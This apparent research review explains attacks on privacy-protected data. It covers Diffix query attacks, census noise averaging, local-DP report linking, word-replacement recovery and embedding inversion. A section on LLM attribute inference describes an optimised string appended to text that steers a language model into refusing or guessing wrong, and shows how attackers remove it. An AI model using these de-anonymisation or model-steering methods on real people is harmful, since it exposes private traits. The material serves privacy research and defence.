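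The attacker compares these possibilities with a likelihood ratio test, which divides the probability density of the observed difference under one hypothesis by its density under the other. A difference of 4 is about 15 times as likely if Anna does not smoke, while a difference of 0 is about 2.6 times as likely if she does. The attacker repeats the procedure with each of the five facts taking the place of the first, then does the same for smokers instead of non-smokers. This gives ten differences from 20 questions, and the attacker multiplies their likelihood ratios together.

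Most of the evidence comes from the spread of the differences, not from the shift of 1 that the noise was meant to hide. Diffix adds more noise to questions with more conditions, which makes the attack more accurate because it widens the gap between the two variances.

Gadotti and colleagues tested the attack on their own implementation of the published design. They built a best-case dataset for the attack, in which every person was identifiable from the known facts and Diffix withheld almost no answers. With five known attributes, the attack was 89.4% accurate according to the paper's abstract and 92.6% according to its main text. On more realistic datasets, accuracy fell to between 64.0% and 68.8% because Diffix withheld many of the answers the attack needed. The attacker also needed a way to confirm that the target's known attributes were unique.

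Aircloak acknowledged the attack in a blog post but called it impractical, because the necessary conditions rarely held in the datasets the company had examined. The attack's low accuracy on realistic data somewhat supports this claim. Gadotti and colleagues then developed a second attack that needed weaker conditions and included a way to check whether they held.

The cloning attack uses dummy conditions, which change a question's wording without changing who matches it. If a question already specifies age 52, adding "and not aged 15" is a dummy condition. The attacker asks the same pair of questions ten times, with different dummy conditions each time. If Anna smokes, both questions in every pair select the same people, so the noise from the dummy conditions cancels and the difference between the two answers is the same each time. If she does not smoke, that noise does not cancel and the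 difference varies. Rounding can make the differences vary slightly even when the noise cancels, so the attacker checks whether their variance is below a threshold.

The attacker also needs to know that Diffix has not withheld the answers, and that the known facts single out Anna or a few people who share her status. The first condition holds if the answer to every question is above zero. To check the second, the attacker asks how many people match all the known facts and proceeds only if the answer is zero, which suggests that Diffix has withheld a very small count. If a set of facts fails these checks, the attacker tries another.

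Gadotti and colleagues ran this attack on three real datasets and on a synthetic set of phone records modelled on real behaviour.

| Dataset | Hidden attribute | Attributes known | Correct, among those attacked | Correct, among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census sample, 30,162 people | Salary class | 10 | 93.3% | 87.0% |
| 690 credit card applications | Whether credit was granted | 15 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
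| US census sample, 199,523 people | Whether the person had income | 40 | 97.1% | 91.6% |
| Phone records, 2 million people | Presence at a given place and time | 6 | 91.3% | 91.3% |

Salary can often be predicted from other facts about a person, so imputation could explain some of this success. Gadotti and colleagues tested this by replacing the salary classes in the smaller census sample with random values. The attack worked about as well as before, so its information came from Diffix's answers. The attack used a median of 304 questions per person. Another version, which never needed more than 32 questions, attacked 55.4% of people with 91.7% accuracy, so a limit on questions would have to be very strict to stop it.

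Aircloak planned a patch, expected in late 2019, that would remove conditions from a query if they had little effect on who matched it. Gadotti and Rocher, presenting *When the Signal is in the Noise*, objected that this left the core vulnerability in place and might create another. The system would have to use the data to decide which conditions to drop, so if it always dropped "not aged 15", an attacker who noticed would learn that nobody in the database was 15.

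Cohen and Nissim attacked the live Diffix system during a programme in which Aircloak paid researchers to find flaws. They wanted to use Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction method, which asks about random groups of people. Diffix made this hard because listing a group's members takes one condition per person, and the noise grows with every condition.

The attack used a single condition that selects a nearly random half of the customers. It multiplies each customer's identification number by 2, raises the result to the power 0.7, and includes the customer if the third digit after the decimal point is below 5. Changing the multiplier, the power and the digit produced 3,500 different groups. The target was a table of bank loans, and the secret was whether each loan had a particular status. Diffix added noise with a standard deviation of 4. In four runs on 73 to 142 customers each, the attack correctly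 recovered every customer's loan status.

In their simulations with 100 people and 2,550 questions, the attack's accuracy fell below 99% at a noise level of σ = 5 and below 95% at σ = 7. At σ = 4, the attacker needed about 1,150 questions to exceed 95% accuracy and 2,050 to exceed 99%. The calculation took less than four seconds on a laptop. The attack on the live system required a list of the customers' identification numbers, but in another simulation Cohen and Nissim used the same method to find which numbers in a range of 100 were in use. They correctly identified 11 out of 12, with no false alarms.

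Aircloak responded by banning mathematical functions on columns in which most values belong to only one person. According to *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice*, Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman got around this in 2020 using a database of taxi rides. The latitude at which a ride began did not count as identifying, partly because many rows recorded it as zero. But within a group of about 450 rides of certain lengths, every latitude was different, and the last digits were effectively random. The researchers used those digits to sort the rides into random groups, which let them recover whether each passenger had paid by cash or card with over 95% accuracy. Working digit by digit, they also recovered about 90% of social security numbers in full. Aircloak then banned arithmetic inside rounding functions, which both reconstruction attacks had used.

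Later versions of Diffix restrict questions much more tightly. *Diffix Elm* (Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that only counts people, grouped by columns such as age and gender, and still uses sticky noise. Francis and colleagues, who include Diffix's developers, say they simplified the system because earlier versions were too hard to use. The change also removed the exclusions, dummy conditions and arithmetic that the attacks relied on. They ran every attack they knew of against the new version and concluded that it provides strong anonymity, though weaker than DP with a small ε. They think the gap matters only against attackers with very unusual prior knowledge. Those tests are useful evidence, but they cannot rule out attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and such attacks defeated earlier versions more than once.

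### Bounded noise in the Australian census tool

The Australian Bureau of Statistics lets the public build tables of census data with an online tool, TableBuilder. Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, studied the algorithm behind it. The algorithm adds noise within a fixed range, such as −2 to 2, replaces small counts with zero, and adds the same noise to the answers to any two questions that match the same people.

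Noise limited to a fixed range cannot give a useful DP guarantee, although it caps the error in every published figure. Suppose the clinic adds a whole number between −2 and 2, each equally likely, and the attacker knows that 187 of the other patients smoke. A published total of 190 then proves that Anna smokes, because the total could not exceed 189 if she did not. If she does smoke, the clinic will publish 190 one time in five.

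The rule about matching groups prevents an attacker from removing the noise by repeating a question and averaging the answers. Asghar and Kaafar got around it by finding different questions whose true answers must agree. For example, an attacker who wants the true number of women in a suburb can add the published number under 30 to the published number aged 30 or over. The sum is the true total plus two noise values. Splitting the women at age 40 instead produces different groups, and therefore new noise, but the same true total. A column with ten categories can divide people into two groups in 511 ways. With noise between −2 and 2, averaging the sums from 200 splits reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.14, so rounding to the nearest whole number almost always gives the exact count.

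In Asghar and Kaafar's test, 400 questions per value were enough to recover the exact counts for a column with more than 100 values. The attack also distinguished true zeros from small counts that the algorithm had replaced with zero. Keeping the range of the noise secret would not have helped much, because another of their attacks found a range of ±5 with over 95% probability from 200 questions, and any range up to ±10 with about 90% probability from at most 1,000.

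Asghar and Kaafar tested the algorithm on synthetic data, partly because the real census data is sensitive. The attack recovers counts and does not by itself reveal anyone's attributes, but an attacker with exact counts can go back to differencing. They conclude that the soundest remedy is to add more noise as the number of questions grows, as DP would require.

### Attacks on a fixed set of tables

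An agency that publishes only a fixed set of tables can avoid attacks that depend on the choice of questions. Mao and colleagues' DeSIA attack still works against such releases, even when they contain fewer totals than there are people in the data.

DeSIA first treats the totals as equations and searches for a set of records that satisfies all of them and includes the target. It then repeats the search with the target's hidden attribute barred from taking the value it had in that solution. If no solution remains, the first value must be correct. If this doesn't settle the value, DeSIA uses statistical inference. The attacker builds 20,000 artificial datasets from similar people, adds the target to each with a randomly chosen value of the attribute, and computes the same totals. A simple classifier then learns which patterns of totals go with each value.

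Mao and colleagues tested this on groups of at least about 450 people from US Census Bureau data, with one published total for every four people. The hidden attribute, which was randomly assigned, was whether a person was Hispanic. DeSIA scored 0.75, compared with 0.64 for the best earlier method and 0.5 for chance. When they excluded people whose attribute could be deduced with certainty from the totals, DeSIA's score fell to 0.67, and its true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.001 fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Much of the risk was therefore to the minority whose attribute could be deduced with certainty.

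Those results are for exact totals. When Mao and colleagues added Laplace noise to each total, DeSIA became less accurate as the noise grew, but it still outperformed the other methods and remained effective at substantial noise levels. A rival attack that only solved equations fell to the level of random guessing. Noisy totals rarely satisfy a set of equations exactly, whereas a classifier can combine many weak clues. This result is consistent with DP's guarantees, because Mao and colleagues set ε separately for each total, and those values add up across the totals.

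### The United States ban on noise

From 1990 to 2010, the US Census Bureau protected the census mainly by swapping attributes between records, according to Desfontaines in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (2026). It adopted DP for the 2020 census because it found that it could reconstruct individual records from its own published tables. Desfontaines writes that the bureau chose DP over other methods that blocked this attack because DP preserved the most useful information.

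On 4 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce banned what it calls noise infusion from all statistics published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order makes coarsening the preferred method of protecting confidentiality, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding numbers or merging small groups. The agencies may withhold figures only as a last resort. In *An American privacy emergency*, a post that other leading researchers co-signed, Dwork (2026) points out that the order bans both swapping and the noise that the Census Bureau has used in its workforce statistics since 2002.

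The order's stated aim is to provide accurate, objective information while balancing accuracy against confidentiality. The complaint about accuracy has some basis. Desfontaines, who opposes the ban, acknowledges that the 2020 figures were less accurate than the 2010 figures and that demographers had to change how they worked with them. But the order does not remove the agencies' legal duty to keep responses confidential, so they cannot simply publish exact figures in the same detail.

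Coarsening a count by rounding it to the nearest ten typically changes it by about 3, roughly twice the error from Laplace noise at ε = 1. In some cases, rounding also gives no protection. If the clinic has 184 smokers not counting Anna, the rounded total is 180 if she doesn't smoke and 190 if she does, so an attacker who knows everyone else's status learns hers for certain.

Merging groups has a similar problem. Dwork describes a county with four beer-related businesses, where merged totals fail to protect their confidential figures even though each total covers more than one business. A simpler case shows why this can happen. If firms A and B together employ 30 people, A and C employ 25, and B and C employ 35, then A must employ 10.

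Dwork and the co-signatories predict less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. They also argue that the order serves political interests and bypassed legally required procedures. As evidence of the motive, they cite a complaint from the Center for Renewing America, founded by White House budget director Russell Vought, that DP would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status from the census. Federal law already forbids the bureau to publish data that would identify an individual's answers.

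The early effects have been delays and less data. Wang (2026), in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, reported in June that the data available for redrawing electoral districts might shrink. By August, the Census Bureau had indefinitely delayed the one-year results of the American Community Survey, its main annual household survey, according to APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026). APDU, an association of public data users, expected the order to affect the survey's five-year results later in the year. The 2030 census products, for which the bureau had planned to use DP, were due for review.

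## Does it help to alter each person's data before it is shared?

People who alter their own data before sharing it do not have to trust a census bureau, or anyone else, with the original data. Random alterations can give them local DP, though the guarantee weakens each time they report again. People can also alter their data to mislead the programs an attacker is likely to use. These changes can be much smaller, but they carry no guarantee against an attacker who adapts.

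### Randomised response

Flipping a quarter of the clinic's smoking entries at random was an example of randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. The 940 patients could flip their own answers by each secretly tossing two coins and giving the false answer if both landed heads. On average, 141 of the 188 smokers and 188 of the 752 non-smokers would say that they smoke, a total of 329. A researcher who knows the rule can use this total to estimate the number of smokers. If nobody smoked, 235 patients (a quarter of them) would still be expected to say they did. Each real smoker raises the expected count by one half, because a smoker says "yes" 75% of the time instead of 25%. The 94 extra "yes" answers therefore correspond to 188 smokers.

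Anna's answer reveals little by itself. If she says she smokes, she is one of about 329 people who said so, of whom 141 really do, and the probability that she smokes rises from 20% to 43%. If she says she doesn't, the probability falls to 8%. The attacker's best guess is "non-smoker" in both cases, so using her answer is no more accurate than calling everyone a non-smoker, which is right 80% of the time.

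The protection weakens if the clinic asks every month and Anna tosses new coins each time. Each "yes" triples the odds that she smokes, and each "no" divides them by three. If she smokes, a year of answers will typically include nine "yes" and three "no". The odds start at 1 to 4 and end at 729 to 4, a probability of 99.5%. An attacker who began with even odds would be right 75% of the time after one answer, 90% after five and 97% after eleven. Attackers can average the noise out of repeated totals for the same reason.

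One remedy is for Anna's phone to toss the coins once, store the noisy answer and give it every time, so that the attacker learns nothing new from the repeated answers. Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues (2023) report in *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* that Google's RAPPOR, which collects data from the Chrome browser, reuses answers in this way. They think such methods may work well when the population figures change slowly.

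Stored answers help less if Anna's status changes. Suppose her phone stores one noisy answer to use while she smokes and another to use while she doesn't. If her reports switch from "yes" to "no" in April, her status must have changed, so the attacker knows for certain that she has smoked at some point. The switch is nine times as likely if she gave up smoking as if she took it up.

Related questions cause a similar problem. If the clinic also asks about nicotine patches, lighters and coughs, each answer has its own stored noise, and each is separate evidence about smoking. People's behaviour on a phone includes many related facts like these.

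### Combining a phone's daily reports

Apple uses a form of local DP called Count Mean Sketch to learn which emojis people type and which websites they visit. When Gadotti and colleagues studied it, a phone could send one report a day on each subject, with ε = 4 for emojis and ε = 8 for websites. Apple set no limit on the total ε.

To report an emoji, the phone picks one of 65,536 hash functions at random. Each function assigns every emoji to one of 1,024 positions in a list. The phone writes a 1 at its emoji's position and a 0 everywhere else, then flips each entry with probability 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)). It sends the list along with the function it used. At ε = 4 the flipping probability is 12%, so the list contains about 122 false 1s, and the true 1 may have been flipped to 0. Even a list without noise would not identify the emoji, because 2,600 emojis share the 1,024 positions.

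An attacker who knows the hash functions can still calculate how likely each emoji is to have produced a given list. At ε = 4, an emoji whose position holds a 1 is about 55 times as likely to have produced the list as one whose position holds a 0. Each report therefore makes some 300 emojis more likely than the rest. If Anna usually chooses a medium-light skin tone, emojis of that tone will be among those 300 slightly more often than expected by chance, and the attacker can detect this excess over many reports.

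The attack combines the reports using Bayes' rule. The attacker sorts the relevant emojis into pools, one for each of six skin tones, with 228 emojis in each. Two of the user's habits are unknown: how often they choose an emoji from any of these pools (γ), and how consistently they then choose their favourite tone (δ). The attacker treats all values of γ and δ as equally likely beforehand and gives each tone i the score

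∫∫ ∏ₜ Σ_z Pr[report t | emoji z] × Pr[emoji z | tone i, γ, δ] dδ dγ.

The attacker scores each tone by considering every emoji that could have produced each report, multiplying the results across reports, and averaging over the possible habits. The attacker guesses the tone with the highest score, and that tone's share of the total score is the attacker's confidence. This confidence closely matched how often the guesses were right, so the attacker can tell which users are most exposed.

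Knowing which emojis are popular helps the attacker, who can then give less weight to those that hardly anyone uses. In the experiments, the better-informed attacker estimated popularity from a million other noisy reports. Apple could do the same, since the system is meant to estimate popularity.

Gadotti and colleagues used the same method to infer users' political leanings. They took 60 news websites, sorted into five groups from left to right, and tried to tell which group a user visited most. The table shows results for simulated users with widely varying habits. Each score is the attacker's success rate, averaged over the full range from guessing about every user to guessing only about those who seem easiest. Random guessing scores 0.20 for news and 0.17 for skin tone.

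| What the attacker infers | ε per report | 7 reports | 30 reports | 90 reports | 180 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News group | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| News group | 1 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| News group | 4 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| News group | 8 (Apple's setting) | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| News group | No noise | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Skin tone, popularity unknown | 4 (Apple's setting) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
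| Skin tone, popularity estimated | 4 (Apple's setting) | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Skin tone | No noise | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With Apple's setting for websites, three months of noisy reports revealed a user's preferred group of news websites almost as well as the true browsing data would have. Popularity made little difference because each group contained only 10 to 14 websites.

When guessing skin tone for all users, the better-informed attacker was right 29% of the time after a week and 64% after six months. After three months, its guesses about the most exposed 5% of users were all correct. Exposure depended heavily on users' habits. After 90 reports, the attack was right 91% of the time about people who made a fifth of their visits to news sites and usually chose the same political group, but only 40% of the time about those who read more widely.

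The attack also worked on the emojis of about 18,000 real Twitter users. Its guesses were right more than half the time however many reports it had, and after 180 reports the most confident fifth of them were right 82.5% of the time. Gadotti and colleagues compare these figures with random guessing. That baseline is exact for the simulated users, whose favourite tones were assigned at random, but it is too low for Twitter if one tone is much more common than the others.

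Lowering ε to 0.1 per report stopped the attacker from doing better than chance. Over 180 reports, these values add up to 18, which guarantees almost no privacy in the worst case, but this attack was far from the worst case. A smaller ε would also make the statistics much less accurate. With 100 million reports, the estimated popularity of a website would be off by about 19% on average at ε = 8 and 175% at ε = 1, even excluding the least popular fifth of sites.

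Apple says that it discards identifiers when reports arrive. If it does this reliably, nobody can link one person's reports, so the attacker has only a single noisy list and the attack fails. Gadotti and colleagues reply that users then have to trust Apple, which local DP was supposed to make unnecessary. In most settings, someone who trusts Apple to remove identifiers could send their true data without identifiers. An independent intermediary could instead shuffle everyone's reports together before Apple received them, which would also block the attack if the intermediary did not collude with Apple.

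### Replacing words with similar ones

A doctor's note has no single entry to flip, so some researchers replace its words at random. Yue, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy for Text Analytics via Natural Text Sanitization*, propose a method called SanText, which uses an embedding of each word in the vocabulary. It replaces word x with word y with probability

Pr[y | x] = C_x × e^(−½ε·d(x, y)),

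where d(x, y) is the straight-line distance between the two embeddings, and C_x makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every word in the vocabulary is a possible replacement, including x itself, but nearby words are likelier. This satisfies metric DP. If two original words lie a distance d apart, the exponential term can differ between them by a factor of at most e^(½εd), and so can C_x, which gives the permitted ratio of e^(εd).

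Chen, Mo and colleagues (2022), in *A Customized Text Sanitization Mechanism with Differential Privacy*, object that a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words offers too many irrelevant replacements. Their method, CusText, divides the vocabulary into groups of about 20 similar words and replaces each word with a random member of its own group. This satisfies ordinary ε-DP within a group but gives no protection between groups, because a word never leaves its group. A variant called CusText+ preserves more of the meaning by leaving very common words unchanged. It uses a standard list of these words that includes "he" and "she", which reveal a patient's sex.

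Both methods are designed to preserve meaning, which limits how well they protect against attribute inference. If "cigarettes" becomes "cigars" in Anna's note, the attacker still has good evidence that she smokes, even without recovering the original word.

Often the attacker can recover the word as well. Word embeddings such as GloVe are public, so anyone who knows ε can calculate every replacement probability and then apply Bayes' rule. Suppose a vocabulary has three words, with "smoker" and "vaper" 1 unit apart and "jogger" 3 units from both. With SanText at ε = 2, "smoker" stays the same 70.5% of the time, becomes "vaper" 26.0% of the time and becomes "jogger" 3.5% of the time. In the clinic's notes, say, 80% of the uses of these words are "smoker", 15% are "jogger" and 5% are "vaper". If "vaper" appears in Anna's altered note, combining each word's frequency with its chance of becoming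 "vaper" gives an 83% probability that the original was "smoker". A naive attacker would guess "vaper", because the method usually leaves words unchanged.

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, prove that the best possible strategy for an attacker who looks at each word alone is to guess the original word that is most probable given the altered one. Their practical version of this attack estimates word frequencies from 1,000 similar sentences. A stronger version also considers context, using a small language model to judge how well each word's ten most likely candidates fit the altered words around it. The attacker trains this model on sentences they have altered with the same method.

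The test of the simpler attack used SanText+, a variant of SanText that leaves most common words unchanged. On movie reviews, the attack recovered 18% of the words it targeted at ε = 2, 65% at ε = 2.8 and 84% at ε = 3.2. On news articles, the figures were 22%, 71% and 89%. Small increases in ε raise the recovery rate this much because SanText multiplies ε by the distance between words.

Against CusText+ at ε = 4, the attack that used context recovered 50.3% of the words under attack in movie reviews, close to the 52.5% that Tong and colleagues estimated an attacker could reach with exact word frequencies. Its success rate was nearly one and a half times that of an earlier attack, which trained a network to reverse the replacements without using the known probabilities. It still recovered 47.3% of the words when the attacker had only one sentence for every hundred under attack. But when the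 attacker's sentences came from movie reviews and the text under attack came from a question-answering dataset, the new attacks did only about as well as older ones.

These figures measure the recovery of words, not traits. An adversary could recover half the words in a note without learning whether the person smokes, or could learn it from a single word.

Repetition weakens word replacement just as it weakens randomised response. A word's most likely replacement is always itself, so an attacker who sees enough altered versions can identify it. Chen and colleagues calculated how many versions an attacker would need to identify a word with 95% confidence. The table compares settings that left movie reviews about equally useful. Programs trained on the altered reviews could tell favourable from unfavourable ones with 80% to 82% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for unaltered reviews.

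| Original word | SanText, ε = 3 per unit of distance | CusText with GloVe, ε = 8 | CusText with an embedding adjusted for synonyms, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Alice | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| car | 1 | 6 | 3,200 |
| happy | 4 | 8 | 1,500 |

With the adjusted embedding, CusText protected "car" and "happy" far better than SanText did, but it barely protected "she" and "Alice", the two words that reveal a person's sex. Chen and colleagues explain that these two words were grouped with largely unrelated words, so the original remained much more likely than any alternative. At ε = 1 the attacker would need 5,500 versions of "she", but the programs' accuracy would fall to 71%.

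The attacker may not need to request the same note repeatedly, because Anna's file might use "she" dozens of times, and CusText would replace each one with a fresh draw from the same group of 20.

### Changing data to mislead a classifier

Local DP adds more noise than Anna needs if she only wants to hide one trait. She can alter her data less by finding the few changes that would make an attacker's classifier guess wrongly. Jia and Gong (2018) borrowed this technique for *AttriGuard* from attacks on machine learning, in which small, carefully chosen changes to an input make a classifier misjudge it.

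The defence was tested on data from 16,238 people who had rated apps in Google's app store. The dataset covered 10,000 apps, with about 23 ratings per person. The hidden trait was which of 25 cities the person had lived in. The defence runs on the user's own device and does not require the true city. The attacker's classifier is also unknown, so the defence relies on its own. Classifiers trained on similar data tend to draw similar boundaries between cities, so changes that cause one to misclassify a person often do the same to another.

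In the first phase, for each of the 25 cities, the defence looks for the smallest set of changes to the user's ratings that would make its classifier predict that city. It calculates which single rating would push the classifier furthest towards the city, changes that rating, and repeats until the classifier predicts the city. If the classifier already predicts Chicago from the user's real ratings, Chicago needs no changes, while Boston might need four.

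In the second phase, the defence picks one of these 25 sets at random and applies it. The user sets a limit on how many ratings it may change on average. Within that limit, the defence chooses the probabilities so that the classifier's answers follow a target distribution as closely as possible. The target might be the share of all users who live in each city, in which case an attacker would learn little beyond what was known about the population. The probability of choosing city i works out as

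pᵢ/(μnᵢ + λ),

where pᵢ is the city's target share, nᵢ is the number of ratings that would have to change, and μ and λ are constants that keep the probabilities and the average number of changes within their limits.

Without the defence, standard classifiers identified the city 39% to 44% of the time, compared with 10% for always guessing the most common one. Changing no more than four ratings on average cut the accuracy of several attacks by 75%, to about that baseline. Local DP needed much more noise for the same reduction. The defence worked less well if the attacker and defender had trained their classifiers on entirely different people, but the attacks' accuracy stayed below 15%.

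Jia and Gong also tried attackers who knew about the defence. One ran AttriGuard on its own training data and trained a neural network on the altered ratings, a method called adversarial training, but this made almost no difference. Another tried to remove the noise. People's ratings tend to follow a limited number of common patterns, so this attacker rebuilt the whole table of ratings from 500 such patterns, hoping the artificial changes would not fit them. Its accuracy fell less than that of most attacks as the number of changes grew, but it started at only 27% and also fell towards the baseline.

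These tests were reasonable by the standards of 2018, but they covered only a few attacks. Earlier defences based on game theory guaranteed protection against the best possible attacker, but they required far too much computation for data of this size, and AttriGuard gives up that guarantee. Jia and Gong acknowledge that better ways of detecting the noise may exist, and that classifiers which are harder to fool would require more changes. A detector might exploit the fact that AttriGuard stops as soon as its classifier's output changes, which may leave the altered ratings unusually close to a boundary. The defence also assumes that a person releases their data only once, so repeated releases could weaken it.

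### Making a language model refuse to guess

An attacker may no longer need to train a classifier, because large language models can guess a person's traits from ordinary online comments and seldom refuse to do so. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a comment about James Bond films whose writer mentions being "a bloke in Montreal". A model concluded from the comment that the writer was male.

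People can apply two proposed defences before they post. The first finds the words that receive the most attention when a language model guesses a trait, prompts a model to explain its guess step by step, and uses another model to reword the revealing parts. The "bloke in Montreal" becomes "a person in a city", and the model then guesses that the writer is female.

The second defence leaves the original text unchanged and appends a string of characters designed to make the model refuse to answer. A program starts with a hand-written phrase and randomly changes a few pieces of it at a time. It first keeps changes that make the model more likely to begin its reply with "I", then those that make the next word more likely to be "cannot" or "apologize". The search can take up to 10,000 steps. It requires the probabilities the model assigns to its next word, so the researchers used it only on models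 whose weights are public.

In tests on synthetic comments, the added string cut the accuracy of Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023, from 53.71% to 1.71%. Part of this drop comes from counting refusals as failures. If the attacker guesses at random whenever the model refuses, accuracy is 14.10%.

Yan and colleagues then tested two attackers who suspected that the text contained such a string. One deleted up to 64 characters from the end, and the other asked GPT-4o, a more capable model, to remove anything that looked out of place.

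| Accuracy in guessing traits | Llama2-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.71% | 57.14% |
| Added string | 1.71% | 0% |
| Added string, attacker deletes the end | 27.43% | 0.76% |
| Added string, attacker cleans the text with GPT-4o | 23.62% | 33.90% |

They conclude that the defence offers substantial protection, since accuracy often remained at little more than half its original level. The figures support this for the two attackers they tried. But adding the string removes no information from the text, so an attacker who deleted it completely would recover the original comment and the original 53.71% accuracy. The remaining protection therefore comes from how clumsily these attackers removed the string. Placing it at the start or in the middle worked about as well against an unsuspecting attacker. This would also defeat an attacker who only trims the end, but a careful reader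 could still find the string.

Rewriting removes some of the evidence itself. Used alone, it reduced Llama2-7B's accuracy to 20–22%, lower than either attacker achieved against the added string. It also works against models whose weights are secret, cutting GPT-4o's accuracy from 71% to about 27%. The benefit varied by trait. In tests with a larger Llama model, accuracy fell from 74% to 7% for location but only from 51% to 41% for income. Rewriting also changes what people say and may leave clues that a stronger model could use.

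One model, Qwen2.5-7B, kept guessing even after it had begun to refuse. For such models, Yan and colleagues search for a string that steers the guess towards a chosen wrong answer, which cut accuracy from 57.52% to 10.29%. This approach is risky for a trait with only two values, because if the string reliably turns "female" into "male", an attacker who knows about the defence can reverse the model's answer. AttriGuard avoids this weakness by choosing its misleading answer at random.

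## How is noise added to embeddings, and how much protection does it give?

Someone who alters a note word by word can only replace each word with another, and even a close replacement may leave the trait obvious. An embedding is a list of numbers, so a designer can change it by any amount. Choosing the amount is difficult because an embedding stays useful for search only with about a thousand times less noise than a strong differential privacy (DP) guarantee would require.

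### The procedure

Suppose the clinic wants to share an embedding of Anna's note. It runs the note through the encoder, then limits the embedding's length, which is its straight-line distance from zero. This is usually done by dividing every entry by the length, which makes the new length 1. For example, an embedding with two entries, 3 and 4, has a length of 5 and becomes 0.6 and 0.8. The clinic then adds a separate random number to each entry and releases the list. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.01, it might release 0.607 and 0.792.

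Bounding the length makes a DP guarantee possible because it limits how far a change to the note can move the embedding. *DP-Forward* (Du, Yue and colleagues, 2023) points out that a central component of modern language models can change its output by any amount after a slight change in its input. Once every embedding has a length of 1, two embeddings can be at most 2 apart, when they point in opposite directions, so the sensitivity is 2 for any encoder. Choosing a different length doesn't help, because the noise has to scale in proportion.

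If the designer adds Laplace noise to each entry separately, it needs a different bound, on the sum of the absolute changes in all the entries. Maheshwari, Denis and colleagues (2022), in *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders*, therefore divide an embedding by the sum of its entries' absolute values. A variant called the generalised Laplace mechanism moves the whole embedding a random distance in a random direction, but it gives only metric DP.

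Anna's own device could do all this if it had a copy of the encoder. It could also run only the first few layers of a network, add noise to their output, and leave the rest to a server. Du and colleagues tried both arrangements and found that noise generally did less damage when added in later layers, because it then passed through fewer calculations.

### Customary noise and guaranteed noise

The textbook formula for Gaussian noise requires σ of about 9.7 when the sensitivity is 2, ε is just under 1 and δ = 0.00001. A typical text embedding has 768 entries, so if its length is 1, a typical entry is about 0.036. The noise in each entry would be about 270 times larger than the entry. The usual noise, with σ = 0.01, is less than a third the size of a typical entry.

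The table shows the guarantee that different amounts of noise provide for a single embedding. It uses an exact calculation because the textbook formula overestimates the noise needed and, as Du and colleagues note, does not hold above ε = 1. The last column gives the highest accuracy anyone could reach when guessing a trait with two equally likely values, in the worst case where the two values produce opposite embeddings.

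| σ per entry | Length of noise, if the embedding's is 1 | ε at δ = 0.00001 | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 | 270 | 0.75 | 54% |
| 1.2 | 33 | 8 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 280 | Almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 21,000 | Almost 100% |

Two notes that differ only in whether the patient smokes will have embeddings much less than 2 apart, so a real attacker would usually do worse than the limit in the last column. But at ε = 21,000 the guarantee is worthless, so only experiments can show whether the usual noise gives any protection.

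The last column applies equally to honest recipients, because DP limits a researcher who wants to know whether Anna's note describes a cough as much as an attacker who wants to know whether she smokes. At σ = 9.7, no program could answer any evenly balanced yes-or-no question about a single note with more than 54% accuracy, even with a better encoder. Designers who want useful embeddings therefore have to accept a much weaker guarantee, combine many people's embeddings, or concentrate the noise where they think the sensitive information lies.

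This limit can also be used to check published results. Du and colleagues trained a network to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable from noisy embeddings, and report 87.4% accuracy at a local ε of 8. With a sensitivity of 2, that ε requires σ = 1.2, and no classifier could then exceed about 80% on their test set, which has nearly equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews. At ε = 1 they report 60.2%, which is also above the limit of about 55%. They give the variance of their noise at ε = 8 as roughly 0.6, but the guarantee requires 1.4. The experiments therefore seem to have used less noise than the stated ε requires.

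### Small noise against text reconstruction

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known test of the usual noise. Its attack, Vec2Text, uses a language model to guess the text behind an embedding. It then repeatedly embeds the guess with the same encoder and uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct it. From embeddings without noise, Vec2Text recovered 92% of short passages exactly. It also recovered 89% of patients' full names from embeddings of hospital notes in which other researchers had replaced the real names with invented ones.

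Morris and colleagues then added Gaussian noise to the embeddings and ran ten rounds of correction. They measured reconstruction with BLEU, which scores the overlap in wording between two texts from 0 to 100. They measured usefulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, by how well a search engine using the noisy embeddings ranked its top ten results.

| σ per entry | Search quality | Reconstruction (BLEU) |
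|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

At σ = 0.01, search quality fell by only 2% on average, and by about 6% in the worst-affected collection of documents, while reconstruction lost most of its accuracy. At σ = 0.1, search failed completely. The drop is abrupt because the engine scores a document by multiplying each entry of its embedding by the matching entry of the query's embedding and adding up the results. If both embeddings have a length of 1 and carry noise at σ = 0.01, the noise typically shifts this score by about 0.014. At σ = 0.1, the shift is about 0.31, which is enough to hide the difference between a relevant document and an irrelevant one.

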